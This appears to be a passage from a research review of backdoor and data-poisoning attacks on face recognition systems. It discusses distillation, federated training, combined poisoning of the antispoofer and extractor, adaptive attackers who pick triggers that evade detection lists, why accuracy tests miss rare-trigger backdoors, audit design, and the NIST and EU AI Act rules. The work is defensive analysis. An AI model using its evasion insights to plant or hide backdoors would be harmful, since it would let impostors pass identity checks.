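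Researchers have not yet measured how an attack's success rate changes as they fine-tune a finished backdoored extractor on clean photos. They could do this by recording the rate after every pass through the data, using both an unusual patch and ordinary sunglasses as triggers. Clean photos include many people in sunglasses under their correct names, which should teach the extractor to tell them apart again. But those photos would not correct its response to a patch that never appears in them.

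In distillation, developers train a small "student" network to produce the same embeddings as a large "teacher", often so that the student can run on a phone. If the teacher has a backdoor but the student trains only on clean photos, the student may never learn the teacher's response to the trigger. Wahida and colleagues mention distillation as a way to purify a poisoned model. However, if the trigger is a common object, the clean photos would include it, and the student would learn to copy the teacher's wrong embeddings. Distillation might therefore remove backdoors triggered by a patch but preserve those triggered by common objects, which are more practical.

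In federated training, each phone trains a copy of the network on its own photos and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which combines them. This would make some defences unusable, because a server that never sees photos or names can't count the images per identity or remove the identity that the network learns fastest. NIST describes attacks in which some participants send malicious changes. Attacks designed for other federated models may work better or worse on a face extractor, because each phone may hold photos of only one or two people, whereas a margin-based loss works by comparing many.

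### More than one poisoned network

Le Roux and colleagues poisoned one network at a time and left combined attacks to future work. They consider a combined attack harder because each network might come from a different supplier. But one company could supply the detector, the antispoofer and the extractor, and a combined attack would then be no harder to arrange than a single backdoor.

Their measurements allow a rough estimate of how much a second backdoor could matter. In the system with the AENet antispoofer and a poisoned MobileFaceNet extractor, the antispoofer limited the patch attack to a survival rate of 19.8%. If AENet had accepted faces with the patch as readily as ordinary live faces, the rate would have been about 93%:

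$$0.990 \times 0.960 \times 0.978 \approx 0.93$$

This is close to the best case for the attacker. When the researchers poisoned AENet itself with a small patch, only 43% of spoofed faces with the patch got past it in the complete system. With that figure instead, the survival rate would be about 42%. Either result would be a large increase, so the experiment is worth running, particularly for buyers who get everything from one vendor.

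Defenses that add components to the system also need more study. Le Roux and colleagues put a network that scores photo quality in front of the antispoofer as a defense. The survival rate of the diffuse trigger fell from 71.3% to 29.8%, but that of the patch rose from 19.8% to 51.3%.

About 54% of the detected faces passed both the quality check and the antispoofer, whereas only 20.5% had passed the antispoofer when it was used by itself. The quality check alone can't explain this increase, because it only rejects faces, so something else must have differed between the two tests. The researchers describe the test with the quality check as preliminary, and its results don't yet show whether such a check helps.

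### Attackers who know the defence

Defences against evasion have a discouraging record against attacks tailored to them. NIST describes one study that used such attacks to bypass ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another that used them to defeat 13 defences. Many of those defences had looked strong against standard attacks.

Poisoning defences for faces have been tested much less against attackers who know how the defence works. The trigger search by Raj and colleagues checks a list of accessories. In their experiments, the attackers used five types of accessory, and the defender's list contained different examples of the same five types, such as another pair of red sunglasses. An attacker who knew about the list would choose a type that wasn't on it. The search might still find a listed object that also works as a trigger, but the experiments don't show how often this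 would happen.

TrueBiometric has a related weakness, because an attacker can use vision-language models too. In an adaptive test, the attacker would run the same models on possible triggers and keep only those that the models did not flag. It would also help to test TrueBiometric against clean-label attacks, which Wahida and colleagues say it addresses. The makeup attack they use to illustrate the threat is not clean-label, because it labels one man's photos with another man's name.

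### Ten people over two days

Physical tests of poisoned models have been small. Chen and colleagues photographed five people, and later studies by Wenger, Dao, Le Roux and their colleagues used ten each. Ten people can form at most 45 different pairs, so some pairs must repeat among the 50 or more tested per day in the sticky-note experiment. That experiment also used only one note design, one extractor and one webcam model.

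The survival rate of about 20% for photos taken on different days comes from so few people that it could be well off. Researchers would need about 250 independent attempts to estimate a true rate of 20% to within five percentage points. Two days are also too few to show whether the rate levels off or keeps falling over the months or years that can separate an enrolment from an attack.

Researchers would need even larger tests to measure how often objects that resemble the trigger activate a backdoor by accident. To support a claim that this happens in fewer than one in 1,000 cases, they would need about 3,000 trials with no accidental activations. They could reduce the work by first running many existing photos of people with ordinary accessories through the model, then limiting physical trials to objects that seem likely to activate the backdoor.

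### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Developers test an extractor on pairs of photos and count the errors. An All-to-One backdoor causes an error only when both photos in a pair contain the trigger. If a share $q$ of the test photos contain it, and the attack succeeds at a rate $a$, the measured false acceptance rate is approximately

$$\text{FAR}_{\text{measured}} = (1-q^2)\,\text{FAR}_{\text{clean}} + q^2 a$$

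Suppose the clean rate is one in 10,000 and the attack always works. If one test photo in 1,000 contains the trigger, only one pair in a million has it in both photos. The measured rate then rises from 1 to about 1.01 in 10,000, which is too small a change to notice. If the trigger is a type of sunglasses that appears in 2% of the photos, four pairs in 10,000 have it in both. The measured rate then rises to about 5 in 10,000, which a careful developer would investigate.

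Ordinary tests are therefore most likely to miss backdoors with rare triggers. This fits the ResNet50 results, in which most poisoned extractors had error rates close to the clean extractor's.

An average error rate can also hide the effects of poison without a trigger. A test with 10,000 people has almost 50 million pairs of different people, so an extractor that confuses only Alice and Bob adds one error in 50 million. For a demographic group that makes up 5% of the same-person pairs, an increase in false rejections from 5% to 15% would raise the overall rate only from 5% to 5.5%. That increase is close to the 0.4-percentage-point difference between the false rejection rates of clean and backdoored ResNet50 extractors. Reporting error rates for each group would expose this kind of damage, but not its cause.

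### What an audit would need

An auditor has to look for behaviour that ordinary test photos don't trigger. The closest existing method for faces is the search by Raj and colleagues. They tested it as a detector on ten clean and ten poisoned networks, and a randomly chosen poisoned network scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 82% of the time.

Ten poisoned networks cannot give the reported detection rate of exactly 94%, so the paper must have averaged over something or counted more networks. The 50% false alarm rate is also uncertain, because five false alarms among ten clean networks would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Even if both published rates are right, only about one in 54 flagged models would have a planted backdoor if one model in 100 were poisoned.

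The search runs once for every label, so to use it on an open-set extractor, the auditor would need the discarded training layer from the vendor. For the 85,742 identities in MS1MV2, with 200 photos and 200 passes for each as in the experiments, the first stage would process about 3.4 billion images, roughly as many as are used to train five clean extractors. An auditor would first need a way to narrow the list of identities, for instance by starting with those that have the most photos.

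Without that layer, an auditor could look for a pattern that makes many strangers match one another and measure how small it can be. Finding such a pattern would not be enough to show that an extractor is poisoned, because FIBA finds them on clean extractors too. But if poisoned extractors respond to much smaller patterns than clean ones, an auditor could use size to detect a backdoor. Testing this would require dozens of extractors of both kinds and a lot of computation, though researchers could begin with small networks.

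A practical audit would also cover what no search of the weights can show. The vendor would need to document where the photos and any downloaded weights came from, and provide hashes to show that they hadn't changed since. The auditor would need access to the training photos, or at least the number of photos under each name. People of different ages and appearances should then try the complete system while wearing the same ordinary objects, to see whether the objects make them match one another. This last test could miss an unusual trigger, but a buyer could run it without seeing the weights or relying on the vendor's honesty.

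### What NIST and the EU AI Act say

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (March 2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks and defences, defines poisoning as an attack during the training stage. It separates data poisoning, in which the attacker controls some of the training samples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters. It also sorts the attacks by effect. Availability poisoning makes the model worse for everyone, while targeted and backdoor poisoning cause particular errors.

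NIST says that ordinary performance measures usually reveal availability poisoning, because accuracy falls sharply. It calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and recommends access controls, data cleaning and records that show where data came from and whether anyone has changed it. These precautions are sensible against outsiders but do less against a supplier who poisons the data before the records begin.

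Poisoning a face recognition gallery changes stored references after training has finished, so it falls outside NIST's definition of poisoning even though it has similar effects. An organisation that used NIST's taxonomy as a checklist could overlook enrolment.

As an example of evasion, NIST cites the identity verification service ID.me, which found more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of other people. For poisoning, NIST cites research demonstrations and gives no comparable count of attempts against face recognition.

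According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, and adversarial examples. Whether a particular face recognition product counts as high-risk depends on how people use it.

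Article 15 does not set a poison rate that systems must withstand or a test they must pass. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. Developers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but they could meet that requirement by truthfully reporting high accuracy for a backdoored extractor. The reference to unauthorised third parties leaves it somewhat unclear whether the article covers a supplier who has permission to provide the data, although the mention of pre-trained components suggests that the drafters had supply chains in mind. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with those of machine learning research.

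These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.
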